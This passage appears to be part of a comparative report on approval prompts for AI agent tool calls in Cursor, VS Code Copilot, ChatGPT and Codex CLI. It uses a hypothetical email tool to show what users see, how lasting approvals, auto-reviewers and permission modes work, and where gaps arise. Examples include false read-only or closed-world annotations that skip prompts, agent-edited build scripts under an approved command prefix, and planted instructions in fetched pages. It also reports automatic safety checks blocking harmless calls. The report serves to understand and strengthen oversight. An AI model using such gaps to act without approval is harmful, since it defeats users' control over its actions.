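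Several users had set Cursor's "Conversation Density" to "Detailed", expecting it to bring the arguments back. This was reasonable because the setting's description is "Choose how much detail Agent tool calls show in the conversation". Cursor's *3.4 · Changelog* also describes "Detailed" as providing nearly complete step-by-step context.

Staff explained that the setting only changes how Cursor groups completed calls in the transcript. It has no effect on the approval prompt.

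Cursor folds completed MCP calls into an "Explored" group with file reads and searches at every density, including "Detailed". A staff member said this in *New version hides agent tool call details in defiance of setting*, correcting their earlier statement that MCP calls had their own rows in the chat. A user who wanted to check a query after it had run might therefore have to open the group first. A fix planned for version 3.27 stopped Cursor from hiding the interactive widgets that some MCP tools return, and a user confirmed that it worked, but it did not change how Cursor folds other calls.

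Cursor had presented its compact chats as a way to read conversations more quickly. Like Claude Code's one-line summaries, they are reasonable for a transcript of finished calls, but an approval prompt has to show the arguments before the call runs. If the same code renders both, a change meant for finished calls can also remove information from the approval prompt. That is probably what happened here, although staff blamed only a change to how tool calls render and didn't link it to the folding.

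Developers can also easily miss this kind of fault. The arguments still reached the server and the tools worked normally once the user clicked "Run", so a test that checked only whether approved calls succeeded would have passed.

### When Cursor fixed it

In early August, staff confirmed that the fault remained in version 3.14 and gave no date for a fix. The only evidence of a fix is one user's post in the main thread saying that the arguments were back in version 3.15.12, and staff didn't confirm this in the thread.

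That version was a Nightly build, an early release for testers. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor IDE* (2026), a log of Cursor's releases, shows that the stable channel was still on 3.15.6 on 11 August and moved to 3.15.19 the next day. Because 3.15.19 is later than the repaired Nightly build, it probably includes the repair, which would mean that the fault lasted about five weeks in stable versions. But the log's entry for 3.15.19 lists only new wording for a subscription plan.

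Cursor's current documentation doesn't establish whether the arrow is available either. It describes the arrow, which opens the arguments, but it also did so while the arrow was missing, as staff acknowledged at the time.

### `send_report` before and during the regression

Even before July 2026, users couldn't always see the whole value by clicking the arrow. *Postgres MCP in Agent Chat* reports that Cursor cut SQL longer than one line with an ellipsis, and that the "Copy" button covered the control for expanding it. *Copy button overlaps expand/collapse arrow on MCP tool call inputs in chat* describes the same fault with another database tool. Both reports concern calls displayed in the chat, and neither makes clear whether the call was still waiting for approval. The user who opened the main regression thread had complained earlier that Cursor showed incomplete arguments and that copying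 them was the only way to get the rest. A user would have to paste the 3,000-character body of `send_report` somewhere else to read it all.

In this table, "not stated" refers to Cursor's documentation and the forum reports. The middle column leaves aside the earlier faults with tool names.

| | Before the regression | During the regression (3.10.20 to 3.15.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | Not stated | Shown in one report, on 3.11.19 |
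| Tool name | Shown | Shown |
| Arguments | Collapsed behind an arrow | Omitted |
| Long values, such as the body | Collapsed; some users could see only part of a long value and had to copy the rest | Omitted |
| Model-written text | The argument values, once opened | No argument values; a short review text after an Auto-review block |
| Editing before approval | Not stated | Not stated |
| Approval scope | One call, or the tool in every chat | One call ("Run"), or later calls as well ("Always Run") |

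## VS Code with GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot is the AI assistant in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In 2025 its users could correct a tool call before approving it, but by late 2026 most could only accept or refuse it. This restriction is documented behaviour, unlike Cursor's missing arguments, which are a bug.

How much a user can do with a prompt depends on the agent harness, the component that coordinates the model, the context and the tools. Microsoft's *Choose an agent harness* lists several. The Copilot harness runs in a separate process called the Agent Host and shares its software with other Copilot products. The Local harness is built into VS Code, and Microsoft will remove it in February 2027. Its name is confusing because the Copilot harness can also run on the user's own machine. In the editor window, the chat title begins with the name of the active harness. Switching models,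 even to a Claude model, doesn't change the harness.

VS Code's prompts can also change quickly. In April GitHub (2026) announced that the editor had moved to weekly releases, and by 25 November it had reached version 1.148 (Microsoft, *VS Code Blog*).

### Messages that a tool writes for itself

VS Code extensions can give Copilot new tools and set the text of the approval prompts for those tools. The text comes from `prepareInvocation`, a method that VS Code calls before `invoke`. `prepareInvocation` can return a title and message for the prompt, and a progress message to show while the tool runs.

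JetBrains' *prepareInvocation*, a page from a Kotlin version of VS Code's programming interface, adds that the method must have no side effects, because the user might refuse and `invoke` might never run.

Suppose `send_report` came from an extension. Its author could write this:

```ts
async prepareInvocation(options) {
  const { to, attachment } = options.input;
  return {
    invocationMessage: 'Sending the report',
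    confirmationMessages: {
      title: 'Send report',
      message: new vscode.MarkdownString(
        `Email ${attachment} to ${to}?`)
    }
  };
}
```

The prompt would show "Email q3-report.pdf to finance@example.com?" This is accurate and much easier to read than raw JSON, but it leaves out the `cc` address and the body. VS Code's guide tells developers to give users enough context to understand what the tool is doing, but doesn't require them to mention every argument.

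VS Code always shows at least a generic confirmation for extension tools, even if `prepareInvocation` returns nothing. JetBrains' *PreparedToolInvocation* describes the confirmation property as a signal that the client should ask the user, but VS Code asks even when an extension tool omits it. Built-in tools do not always need confirmation. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explained in 2025 that the tool for reading files ran automatically, while the one for installing extensions always needed confirmation.

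An MCP server has no equivalent of `prepareInvocation`, so it can't supply a custom message for a particular call. VS Code instead builds the prompt from the tool's name and the model's arguments. This prompt is less readable than a good custom message, but it is harder to abuse because the server can't replace the arguments with a reassuring summary.

Some MCP servers also display small interactive interfaces in the chat, called MCP apps, which can have their own confirmation buttons. According to Microsoft's *Chat participants (deprecated)*, these buttons don't replace VS Code's approval. A user might click "Send" in the app and still have to approve `send_report`.

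### What appears in each prompt

For a generic tool such as `send_report`, the user sees the tool's name and must expand the details to read the inputs, according to an earlier edition of Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*. The later edition tells users to review the inputs and the command, file or destination the tool will act on, but no longer tells them to expand anything. This difference in wording doesn't establish that the layout changed. If it didn't, a user who clicks "Allow Once" without expanding the prompt has checked only the tool's name, as in Cursor before July 2026.

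Prompts for terminal commands, file access and web fetches are more informative at first glance. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* refers to the command, path or site "shown in the confirmation". In all three types of prompt, "Allow Once" is the default button, and a dropdown holds the broader approvals. Microsoft doesn't specify how VS Code displays a command too long for the prompt, or whether it truncates one.

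VS Code has two controls for file edits that look like approval. One is a prompt, announced in September 2025 with version 1.104, that asks for confirmation before the agent changes certain sensitive files (GitHub, 2025). The other is the pair of "Keep" and "Undo" controls, which appear after an edit. The file on disk has already changed by then, so "Keep" only marks the change as reviewed. Another program that watches the file may have acted on the new version before the user reads it.

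The Copilot harness initially lacked these review controls in the editor. Microsoft added a first version in 1.143 and completed it in 1.144, on 28 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Microsoft's announcements. Changes that the agent makes through terminal commands don't appear in this list of edits, so the command in the approval prompt may be the user's only advance notice of them.

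Version 1.145 (4 November 2026) introduced three chat view modes: Conversation, Verbose and Compact. Verbose keeps tool calls expanded, while Compact, the default, folds finished ones into summary rows. Releasebot's copy of the release notes describes these as changes to how the conversation looks and doesn't mention approval prompts. In Cursor, the "Detailed" setting had no effect on approval prompts.

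Users can also answer some prompts aloud. Version 1.144 added spoken approval and refusal in 25 languages to the experimental Voice Mode, and an ambiguous reply doesn't count as approval. The release notes don't specify which arguments, if any, the voice reads out. Reading the 3,000-character body of `send_report` aloud would take several minutes, so a summary seems likely.

### From editable to read-only

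In March 2025 GitHub announced that users could edit a suggested terminal command in the chat before running it. VS Code also let them edit other tools' inputs. Microsoft's guide for the Local harness still includes the steps: the user clicks the chevron next to the tool's name, changes the values, and selects "Allow".

In the Copilot harness, by contrast, generic and terminal tool confirmations "are read-only", according to the same guide. A user who wants different values should reject the call and tell the agent what to change. The rule covers MCP calls and shell commands. Extension tools can still have editable fields, and the guide doesn't discuss editing in file or web prompts.

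| | Copilot harness | Local harness |
|---|---|---|
| Generic tool | Read-only | Editable if the prompt provides fields |
| Terminal command | Read-only | Editable if the prompt provides fields |
| Extension tool | Editable if the prompt provides fields | Editable if the prompt provides fields |
| If the values are wrong and read-only | Skip the call and tell the agent | Skip the call and tell the agent |

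Releasebot's copy of the release notes for versions 1.133 to 1.145 (August to early November 2026) has no entry announcing the change. Most likely, users moved to the Copilot harness, whose prompts don't have editing, and Microsoft never removed it from an existing prompt. Microsoft was gradually making this harness the default by version 1.142 (14 October) and completed the switch for new sessions in 1.143, later that month. Most people therefore probably lost editing in autumn 2026, when their own default changed.

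Without editable fields, a small correction can mean reviewing the whole call again. Suppose the `cc` address in `send_report` is wrong. With editable fields, the user deletes the address and clicks "Allow", and the other four arguments stay unchanged. With a read-only prompt, the user skips the call and types "leave out the cc", and the model writes the whole request again, including the 3,000-character body. The model will probably copy the text faithfully, but it isn't guaranteed to, so the user has to reread the email or risk approving other changes unnoticed.

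Read-only prompts have the advantage of keeping the model's record of what ran accurate, since the user can't change the values it requested. But a client can also allow edits and notify the model of them, as Claude Code's Write tool does. Microsoft's guide doesn't give a reason for its choice.

Until Microsoft removes the Local harness, anyone who depends on editing can select it in the editor's Chat view if their organization permits it.

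### What a lasting approval covers

The dropdown in Copilot harness prompts offers narrower approvals than "always allow this tool". The table applies Microsoft's rules to some examples, assuming no other rule matches.

| The user approves | Later calls that run without a prompt | Later calls that still prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The exact command `npm run build` | The same command | `npm run build -- --watch` |
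| The prefix `npm run build` | `npm run build -- --watch` | `npm run deploy` |
| Fetching from `https://example.com` | Other fetches from that host | `http://example.com` and `https://sub.example.com` |
| Reading one file | Reading that file | Editing that file, or reading another |
| Reading a folder | Reading any file in it | Editing files in it |

The folder option can be much broader than it sounds. It covers the nearest parent Git repository, if there is one, and otherwise the folder that contains the file. For a file at `work/reports/2026/q3.csv`, approving the folder gives the agent access to everything in `work` if `work` is the repository, but only to `2026` if there is no repository.

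Approving a command prefix is also risky because an agent may be able to change what the command does. For example, `npm run build` runs whatever build script the project's `package.json` file defines, so an agent that can edit that file can change the script without changing the approved command.

Approvals marked "in this Session" expire when the session ends, while "Always Allow" survives a restart. For a terminal command on the user's own machine, "Always Allow" adds a rule to the user's settings, which VS Code applies in every project. Some prompts in the Local harness let the user limit an approval to one workspace, but Microsoft lists no such option for the Copilot harness. Remote sessions keep separate approvals, so an approval given on a laptop doesn't apply on a server.

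Users can also write rules by hand. A rule set to `true` lets a command run, and one set to `false` requires a prompt, even if the user has approved the command for the session. For a compound command, VS Code normally checks each part and skips the prompt only if every part matches a `true` rule and none matches a `false` one. Microsoft warns that this checking is imperfect. For example, VS Code reads zsh and fish commands with a bash grammar and can miss differences in syntax.

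A `false` rule doesn't guarantee a prompt either. In the Copilot harness, the runtime can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before VS Code checks the rules, so a command that matches the rule can still run without a prompt.

MCP tools have coarser approval scopes. The "Manage Tool Approval" screen groups tools by server and lets the user pre-approve one tool or the whole server. Approving `send_report` therefore covers every recipient. The user can also mark a tool as ineligible for automatic approval, which removes the option of lasting approval from its prompt. This is probably the best setting available for a tool that sends email.

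### Separate approval for a request and its response

Fetching a web page carries two risks, and the Local harness has an approval for each. Suppose the agent wants to open `https://example.com/api/status`.

The first approval covers the request. It protects against private data leaving the machine, since a web address can carry it to whoever runs the site. The second covers the response. It comes after the download and lets the user check the page for planted instructions before it enters the chat and the model reads it. Approving the request doesn't approve the response, and a site on VS Code's Trusted Domains list skips only the first approval.

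The two can have different rules:

```json
"chat.tools.urls.autoApprove": {
  "https://example.com/api/*": {
    "approveRequest": true,
    "approveResponse": false
  }
}
```

With this setting, the agent can contact any address under `/api/` without asking, but the user reviews each result. This makes sense for a company's own bug tracker, for example, because sending it a request is harmless but strangers can write the text it returns.

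Microsoft describes this two-step approval only for the Local harness. The Copilot harness prompts for approval of the host before a fetch, but the guide doesn't mention a second prompt for the downloaded text. The "Always Allow Fetching" option saves approval only for requests, not for responses. When Microsoft removes the Local harness in February 2027, the review of web responses may disappear too.

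The "Manage Tool Approval" screen makes the same division for other tools. One setting lets a tool run without approval, and another lets its result be added to the chat without review.

### Whether a prompt appears at all

Each Copilot session has a permission level:

| Level | When the user sees a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual permissions (the default) | When no rule, saved approval or runtime decision has already allowed the call |
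| Assisted permissions | When an automatic reviewer doesn't approve the call |
| Allow all | Never |

In April 2026 the choices were called Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. Autopilot is now a separate mode in the Copilot harness. It approves every tool call and answers the agent's questions for the user.

Assisted permissions became generally available in version 1.144, though the Local harness doesn't have this level. A language model assesses the risk of each call, and VS Code asks the user for approval if the risk is higher or the assessment is inconclusive. In Cursor's Auto-review, a blocked call goes back to the agent first and may never reach the user.

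An email to two colleagues could easily be judged low risk, so `send_report` might run without a prompt here too. Marking the tool as ineligible for automatic approval should prevent this, since Microsoft's guide says that setting always requires manual approval. But the guide also says Allow all runs every call without confirmation, and it doesn't specify which setting takes precedence.

Users can also end up without approval prompts by accident. In the Agents window, a separate VS Code window for managing sessions, a user can start a session in its own Git worktree to keep the agent's changes separate. Worktree sessions always use Allow all. The worktree protects the main copy of the code from unwanted edits, but it can't undo actions outside the code, such as sending an email.

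### Visual Studio

Visual Studio, a separate Microsoft product from VS Code, has its own version of Copilot's agent. According to Microsoft's *Get started with GitHub Copilot agent mode*, the agent asks for confirmation before running a terminal command or using a tool that isn't built in. New MCP tools are off until the user selects them, so the user would have to select `send_report` before a confirmation prompt for it could appear.

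In the "Allow" dropdown, users can approve a tool for the current session, for the current solution (Visual Studio's term for a group of related projects) or for all future calls. The solution option is a useful middle choice that the Copilot harness in VS Code doesn't list. The guide doesn't describe narrower approval by command prefix, host or file. It also doesn't specify which arguments the prompt displays or whether users can edit them.

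### `send_report` in VS Code and Visual Studio

The table covers the case where `send_report` comes from an MCP server and VS Code is set to Manual permissions. "Not stated" means the information is not in Microsoft's guides. The table omits a reported rendering problem in Copilot Chat's dialogs.

| | VS Code, Copilot harness | VS Code, Local harness | Visual Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server name | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
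| Tool name | Shown | Shown | Not stated |
| Arguments | Collapsed, according to the earlier edition of the guide | Collapsed behind a chevron | Not stated |
| Long values, such as the body | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Model-written text | The argument values, once expanded; any added summary is not stated | The argument values, once expanded; any added summary is not stated | Not stated |
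| Editing before approval | No; the user skips the call and tells the agent what to change | Possible if the prompt provides editable fields | Not stated |
| Approval scope | One call; the tool or its whole server through "Manage Tool Approval"; other choices in the prompt are not stated | The same, with workspace-wide approval where supported | One call, or the tool for the session, the solution or all future calls |

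## ChatGPT apps and connectors

ChatGPT can send email, edit documents and update records in services such as Gmail, Notion and Slack. OpenAI documents two versions of the approval prompt for these actions. In developer mode, the user can open the complete arguments of each call. For ordinary conversations, OpenAI's help pages describe only a card about the app and the proposed action.

### Connectors, apps, plugins and developer mode

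OpenAI has changed its vocabulary several times since 2025, and older names survive in forum posts and guides.

| Term | Meaning in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Connector | An older name for an app |
| App | A connection between ChatGPT and an outside service, such as Google Drive |
| Plugin | A package that can contain apps, skills (instructions for a task) or both |
| Custom MCP server | A server that users or their company connect themselves |
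| Developer mode | A setting that gives ChatGPT full MCP support, for tools that read and tools that write |

When OpenAI launched developer mode in September 2025, VentureBeat reported that the switch was under "Connectors" in the settings. It is now under "Security and login". OpenAI turned its app directory into a plugin directory on 9 July 2026, according to its *Controles administrativos, segurança e conformidade em aplicativos (Enterprise, Edu e Business)*. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says that installing a plugin doesn't loosen the approval rules of the apps inside it.

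Developer mode is also no longer the only way to add an MCP server. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, updated in October 2026, tells users to add one from the Plugins page and acknowledge a risk warning. A user could therefore see either version of the prompt for a tool like `send_report`.

OpenAI's pages differ on who can use these features. The developer mode guide lists Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education accounts. The October page limits full MCP support to Business, Enterprise and Education accounts, and limits Pro users to read-only tools.

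### Developer mode: the full JSON, one click away

In developer mode, each tool call has a small arrow that expands to show the full JSON of its input and output, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*. Write actions require confirmation by default, and OpenAI advises users to review the input carefully before confirming.

For `send_report`, the expanded view would show the raw values of all five arguments, including the `cc` address, so the user doesn't have to trust a summary of the email. Under this report's definitions, the arguments are collapsed, and the guide doesn't specify what the user sees before expanding them.

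VentureBeat reported at the launch that developers could inspect the inputs and "expected outputs" before a write ran. Only the inputs can be complete at that point because the server hasn't received the call yet, so a user can check where an email is going but not whether the server will accept the email.

JSON is exact, but an email is hard to read in it because line breaks inside a value are written as `\n`. Unless ChatGPT reformats the text, the 3,000-character body would appear as one block with `\n\n` between paragraphs. The two addresses would be much easier to check than the body.

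### Ordinary conversations: a card and its details

Outside developer mode, ChatGPT may show an approval card before an action runs. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, updated in late August 2026, says the card covers the app and the proposed action. It tells users to review the app, the account and the action before approving. The account matters when someone has connected both a work and a private mailbox, because the arguments of `send_report` don't identify the sender.

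The help page doesn't mention raw arguments. It also doesn't specify whether the model, the app or ChatGPT's own code writes the description on the card, so a user can't tell how far to trust the description.

Two hands-on tests from June 2026 give a better idea of the card, though only for email through Gmail or Outlook on the web. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, a dialog summarized the action and offered "Allow" and "Deny", but the exact email stayed collapsed until the journalist clicked "Details".

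iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT’s new send email feature* describes an earlier step. ChatGPT first put the draft in an editable block with the recipient, the subject and the full text. A confirmation dialog followed the first time, and the reviewer describes it as showing exactly what ChatGPT planned to send. The review doesn't mention a "Details" button, so the two accounts may describe different layouts or the same one less precisely.

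The editable block is a good design for email because the user can read and correct the message in a familiar form before any dialog appears. But it is part of ChatGPT's own email feature, and neither test shows that a custom tool such as `send_report` would get one.

An app can show its own interface, called a widget, in the conversation, but the widget can't preview a call that is waiting for approval. According to OpenAI's *Reference* for plugin developers, ChatGPT withholds the call's arguments from the widget until the user approves. The user therefore depends on ChatGPT's own card to check the call.

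### When ChatGPT asks

Whether the card appears depends on the app's permission setting and on the action's context.

| Setting | What runs without a card | What the user may have to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing | Reading and changes |
| Allow read actions | Reading | Changes |
| Allow low-risk actions | Actions that ChatGPT considers low-risk | Higher-risk actions, unless ChatGPT denies them |
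| Allow all actions | All supported actions | Normally nothing |

ChatGPT defaults to "Allow low-risk actions" unless an account, workspace, app or connection setting overrides it. "Allow all actions" isn't in the standard account-wide menu, but it may be available for an individual app or connected account. Guides from July 2026 may use older labels, such as "Important actions" and "Never ask".

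OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that can require additional review, so `send_report` would probably produce a card under the default setting, but the help page doesn't guarantee it. "Always ask" and "Allow read actions" are safer for a user who wants to check every recipient.

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) is less consistent. It states in one passage that ChatGPT requires confirmation before external write actions, but in another that administrators can limit confirmation to important or potentially sensitive actions. The newer help pages agree with the second passage, so some writes may not produce a confirmation card.

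OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* set out separate approval rules for some situations in November 2026. In a voice conversation, the user responds to approval requests with on-screen controls. A task triggered by an event, such as a new Gmail message, pauses until the user reviews any action that needs approval. For financial transactions through plugins, the provider controls the confirmation, and each trade needs its own confirmation even if the user has saved a permission for the app.

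### How `readOnlyHint` separates reads from writes

In developer mode, ChatGPT distinguishes read tools from write tools by `readOnlyHint`, the annotation a server uses to mark a tool as read-only. If the hint is missing, ChatGPT treats the tool as a write tool, even if it only reads data.

Taylor, in *Quick Fix*, documented this soon after the launch. Taylor's server could only read articles, comments and user profiles from the website dev.to, but ChatGPT labelled all the server's tools as write tools. After Taylor added `readOnlyHint: true` and `openWorldHint: true`, which marks contact with outside systems, to each tool, they appeared as read-only. The before and after screenshots are timestamped about 15 minutes apart on the evening of 10 September 2025.

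The change affected only the label, so the tools behaved as before. If the `reports` server falsely marked `send_report` as read-only, ChatGPT could treat sending an email as a read and, in developer mode, might not show its default confirmation for writes.

OpenAI partly protects against this for public plugins by requiring correct annotations in its submission rules. It names wrong or missing annotations as a common cause of rejection. It doesn't verify custom apps, so their users have to trust whoever runs the server. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* tells developers that annotations help ChatGPT and Codex decide when to ask for approval but don't replace checks on the server.

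A correct hint hasn't always prevented prompts either. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, an undated forum thread, a developer had set `readOnlyHint` to true but still had to allow or deny each call, and the call details showed a "write" badge. A second user confirmed the behaviour. Unnecessary prompts are safer than missing ones, but people who must approve dozens of harmless searches may stop reading the cards.

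### What a remembered approval covers

In developer mode, ChatGPT can remember a user's approval or refusal of a tool for the rest of a conversation. It prompts the user again in a new conversation or after a page refresh.

If a user has ChatGPT remember an approval of `send_report`, the approval covers any recipient, as it would on Cursor's allowlist. OpenAI therefore advises users to remember an approval only for an application they trust to make further changes without asking. A careless click can do less damage in ChatGPT than in Cursor, because ChatGPT remembers the approval only for the current chat, while Cursor's allowlist applies in every chat.

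Ordinary conversations have a different set of buttons, and not every card offers all of them:

| Button | What it approves |
|---|---|
| Allow, or Allow once | The current action |
| Allow low-risk actions | The current action and later low-risk actions through the same connected account |
| Always allow | The current action and later supported actions, without repeated prompts |

On a card for an email, the middle button approves that email and also lets ChatGPT take any low-risk action the account supports without a card. ChatGPT judges the risk, so a later email may still need a card if ChatGPT considers it a higher risk.

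"Always allow" is available only for eligible personal accounts that the user has explicitly connected. It isn't available to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting apps in ChatGPT* notes that workspace members may instead get prompts whose answers apply once or for one conversation.

None of these buttons limits a lasting approval to one kind of action. A user who maintained a project backlog in Notion asked for this option in *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, after having to confirm every change to a page's properties. The user also suggested approvals limited to selected pages or to 30 minutes.

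### What workspace administrators can change

Administrators can set a default permission for the whole workspace and, where ChatGPT supports it, a different one for a single app. They can also turn an app's read and write actions on or off, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Another setting determines whether actions an app adds later become available automatically. Some apps don't offer these action controls.

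For custom MCP servers, ChatGPT keeps a frozen snapshot of the tools and inputs that an administrator approved. Changes to those definitions don't apply until an administrator reviews and publishes them. If the `reports` server later added a `bcc` argument, ChatGPT wouldn't adopt it until then. But the snapshot doesn't cover the server's code, which could start sending copies elsewhere without changing the tool's definition.

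Enterprise administrators have a more precise control, Parameter Constraints, which restricts the values a tool accepts. The whitepaper's example limits the `to` field of an email tool to approved domains. This protects users who never open the details of a call. `send_report` would need a second constraint on `cc`, because a constraint on `to` wouldn't stop a copy from going to an outside address.

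Workspace Agents, which members of an organization build for particular jobs, follow separate rules. The builder decides which app actions the agent can use and when it asks for approval. OpenAI's administrator guide lists no setting that makes ChatGPT show more of the arguments on an approval card.

### When OpenAI's checks block a call

OpenAI also runs its own safety checks and says it may block some especially risky actions instead of asking the user to approve them.

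Users report that the message begins "This tool call was blocked by OpenAI's safety checks" and asks them to double-check what they are sending. It doesn't identify the argument or the rule that caused the block. In *Write actions blocked on custom MCP server*, the owner of a Business workspace also received a message that the write tool had returned no response. The server's logs contained no request, so the call had never reached the server.

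The checks sometimes stop harmless calls. In mid-2026, *ChatGPT App MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks* reported that the checks had blocked a flight search by a tool that couldn't book or change anything. A reply in the thread, apparently from OpenAI, acknowledged the problem and promised to tune the checks. Claude Code lets users review a blocked call and overrule its automatic reviewer, but OpenAI's help pages don't describe a similar option for these blocks.

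ChatGPT can also show a prompt for a call on one device and block the same call on another. In May 2026, a developer reported in *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP* that a tool for deleting map zones always produced a confirmation dialog on the web and iOS. On two Pixel phones with version 1.2026.125 of the Android app, no dialog appeared and the call never reached the server. The Dropbox app did produce a dialog on Android, so the fault didn't affect every app. Support staff escalated the case, but the thread doesn't record a fix.

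### `send_report` in ChatGPT

"Not stated" means OpenAI's documentation doesn't cover the point. The June 2026 tests covered ChatGPT's own email feature, so they are only a guide to how a custom tool might look.

| | Developer mode | App in an ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | Not stated | The card describes the app; whether it names the server is not stated |
| Tool name | Not stated | The card describes the action; whether it names the tool is not stated |
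| Arguments | Collapsed; full JSON once expanded | Not stated; the exact email was behind "Details" in one June 2026 test |
| Long values, such as the body | In the expanded JSON; layout not stated | Not stated |
| Model-written text | The argument values, once expanded; any added summary is not stated | The card has a description, but its author is not stated |
| Editing before approval | Not stated | Not stated for the card; possible in the email draft in one June 2026 test |
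| Approval scope | One call, or the tool for the rest of the conversation | One call; later low-risk actions through the same account; or all supported actions on eligible personal accounts |

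## Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline and other open-source clients

OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are coding agents for the terminal, and Cline is one for code editors. All three are open source, so anyone can read the code that builds their approval prompts. When developers fix a display bug, the public record often includes the cause and the code change.

OpenOxide's *Approval Flow* compares the approval prompts of Codex CLI, OpenCode and Aider. It cites files and line numbers but gives no date or commit (a saved state of a project's code) to show which versions of the code it describes. It was online by April 2026, and details may have changed since.

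### Shell commands and file edits in Codex CLI

Codex CLI prompts for approval mainly when an action would go outside its sandbox. As of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual preset lets Codex read files, edit them and run commands in the working folder without asking. Codex asks before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network.

According to OpenOxide, when a command needs approval, Codex prints it after a `$` sign with syntax colouring. If the request includes a reason, Codex shows the reason in italics above the command. OpenOxide mentions no limit on the command's length. For a file edit, the prompt summarises the changes with file paths and change counts. Pressing Ctrl+A opens the current request in a full-screen view, which helps with long diffs.

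The choices depend on the type of request:

| Request | Approval for one request | Broader approval |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | "Yes, proceed" | Later commands that start with the same prefix, under a saved rule |
| Network access | "Yes, just this once" | The same host, for the session |
| File edit | "Yes, proceed" | The same files, for the session |

In all three cases the user can also refuse and tell Codex what to do differently. Ctrl+C refuses the current request and cancels all the others waiting behind it.

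The prefix option used to propose some prefixes that ran over several lines and made the prompt unreadable. Codex's pull request 8734, *fix: truncate long approval prefixes when rendering*, removed the option whenever the prefix contains a line break, but the user can still approve the command once. Claude Code's August rule similarly withdraws "don't ask again" when the terminal can't display the whole call.

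Codex's protocol files used to describe a session approval as covering identical commands run from the same folder. In February 2026, *feat: include available decisions in command approval requests* changed this to "future prompts in the same session-scoped approval cache". The new description may match the code more accurately, but developers can no longer learn from it which later commands will run without a prompt.

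### Missing arguments in Codex CLI's MCP prompts

For an MCP call, Codex CLI prints only some of the arguments, each as a `name: value` line. The evidence is a test with four arguments in a March 2026 code change, *fix(core): preserve tool_params for elicitations (#14769)*. The third argument is a 133-character note whose wording makes clear that the prompt should truncate it, and the fourth is named `ignored_after_limit`. The prompt is therefore meant to display three arguments and cut long values somewhere before the 133rd character.

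`send_report` has five arguments, so two would be missing. Which two depends on the order. If Codex kept the model's order, the user would see `to`, `cc` and `subject`, and miss the attachment and the body. In alphabetical order the user would see `attachment`, `body` and `cc`, and approve an email without seeing its main recipient. Even if the body made the list, the visible part would be less than

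133 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 4.4 percent

of it. Claude Desktop's sideways scrolling is awkward, but it lets the user reach every value. The Codex test doesn't establish a way to reach the rest, and OpenOxide doesn't specify whether the full-screen view would include it.

The limit keeps a long email from filling a small terminal, but a "show more" control would do that without hiding the recipient.

Codex also replaces technical names with friendlier ones for selected tools. The question might be "Allow Calendar to create an event?", with `calendar_id` labelled "Calendar". Before the March change, Codex renamed the arguments in the data it attached to the approval request as well. It now keeps the original names there and stores the labels separately, so an interface built on Codex can display either.

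A user can approve an MCP call once or for the session. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the session option to February 2026, when it was labeled "Allow and remember". Matin's *add(core): arc_monitor (#13936)* changed the terminal's wording from "Approve Once" to "Allow" and "Allow for this session".

### How annotations decide whether Codex CLI asks

Codex CLI's default for MCP calls depends on each tool's annotations. It skips the prompt in two cases: when the server labels the tool read-only without also labelling it destructive, and when the server labels it both non-destructive and closed-world, meaning that the tool doesn't reach outside systems. Yao and colleagues traced this rule in the source at commit `c6fce1ca`. Written out, it works like this:

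| Read-only | Destructive | Reaches outside systems | Does Codex CLI prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes or no | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Yes |
| No | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No annotation | No annotation | No annotation | Yes |

A carelessly written server may label a tool as both read-only and destructive, as in the second row, even though the labels contradict each other. Codex checks the destructive label first, a behaviour that *require approval for destructive MCP tool calls (#12353)* introduced.

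Sending an email adds something without deleting anything, so a server could accurately label `send_report` as non-destructive, not read-only and open-world (it contacts outside systems). Codex would then prompt for approval. If the server falsely labeled the tool closed-world, the email would go out without a prompt.

Users can make this rule stricter. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (2026), version 0.144.0 (July 2026) added an approval mode called `writes`, in which only tools labelled read-only run without a prompt. This mode would prompt the user before running an email tool falsely labelled closed-world, but not one falsely labelled read-only. Codex can also disable an app's destructive tools completely, but that setting depends on the same labels.

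### What Codex's automatic reviewer leaves to the user

With Auto-review on, a second agent decides on requests that would otherwise wait for a person, including commands that need to leave the sandbox and MCP calls that need approval. Since version 0.147.0 (August 2026), users have been able to turn it on for a session with the `--approve-for-me` flag (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

In the Codex app, each review appears as an item with a status of Reviewing, Approved, Denied, Aborted or Timed out. The item can include a risk level and an assessment of whether the user authorized the action. OpenAI's guide doesn't specify whether the item shows the call's arguments.

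When the reviewer refuses, its explanation goes to the main agent, which has to find a safer approach or stop and ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn, Codex displays a warning and ends the turn.

To retry a refused action in the terminal, the user enters `/approve` and chooses from a list of up to ten recent refusals. This allows that exact action to be tried once more, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse it again, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* (May 2026). Claude Code requires that the user be able to read a blocked call in full before approving it, but OpenAI's guide describes no such condition.

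The reviewer also gets better information than a person might. It receives the exact approval request and a compact transcript of the conversation. For `send_report`, it should therefore see all five arguments, while the March version of the ordinary prompt would have shown a user three. Auto-review does not cover requests to control a particular desktop application, which still go to the user.

### Gemini CLI, Cline, Continue and Zed

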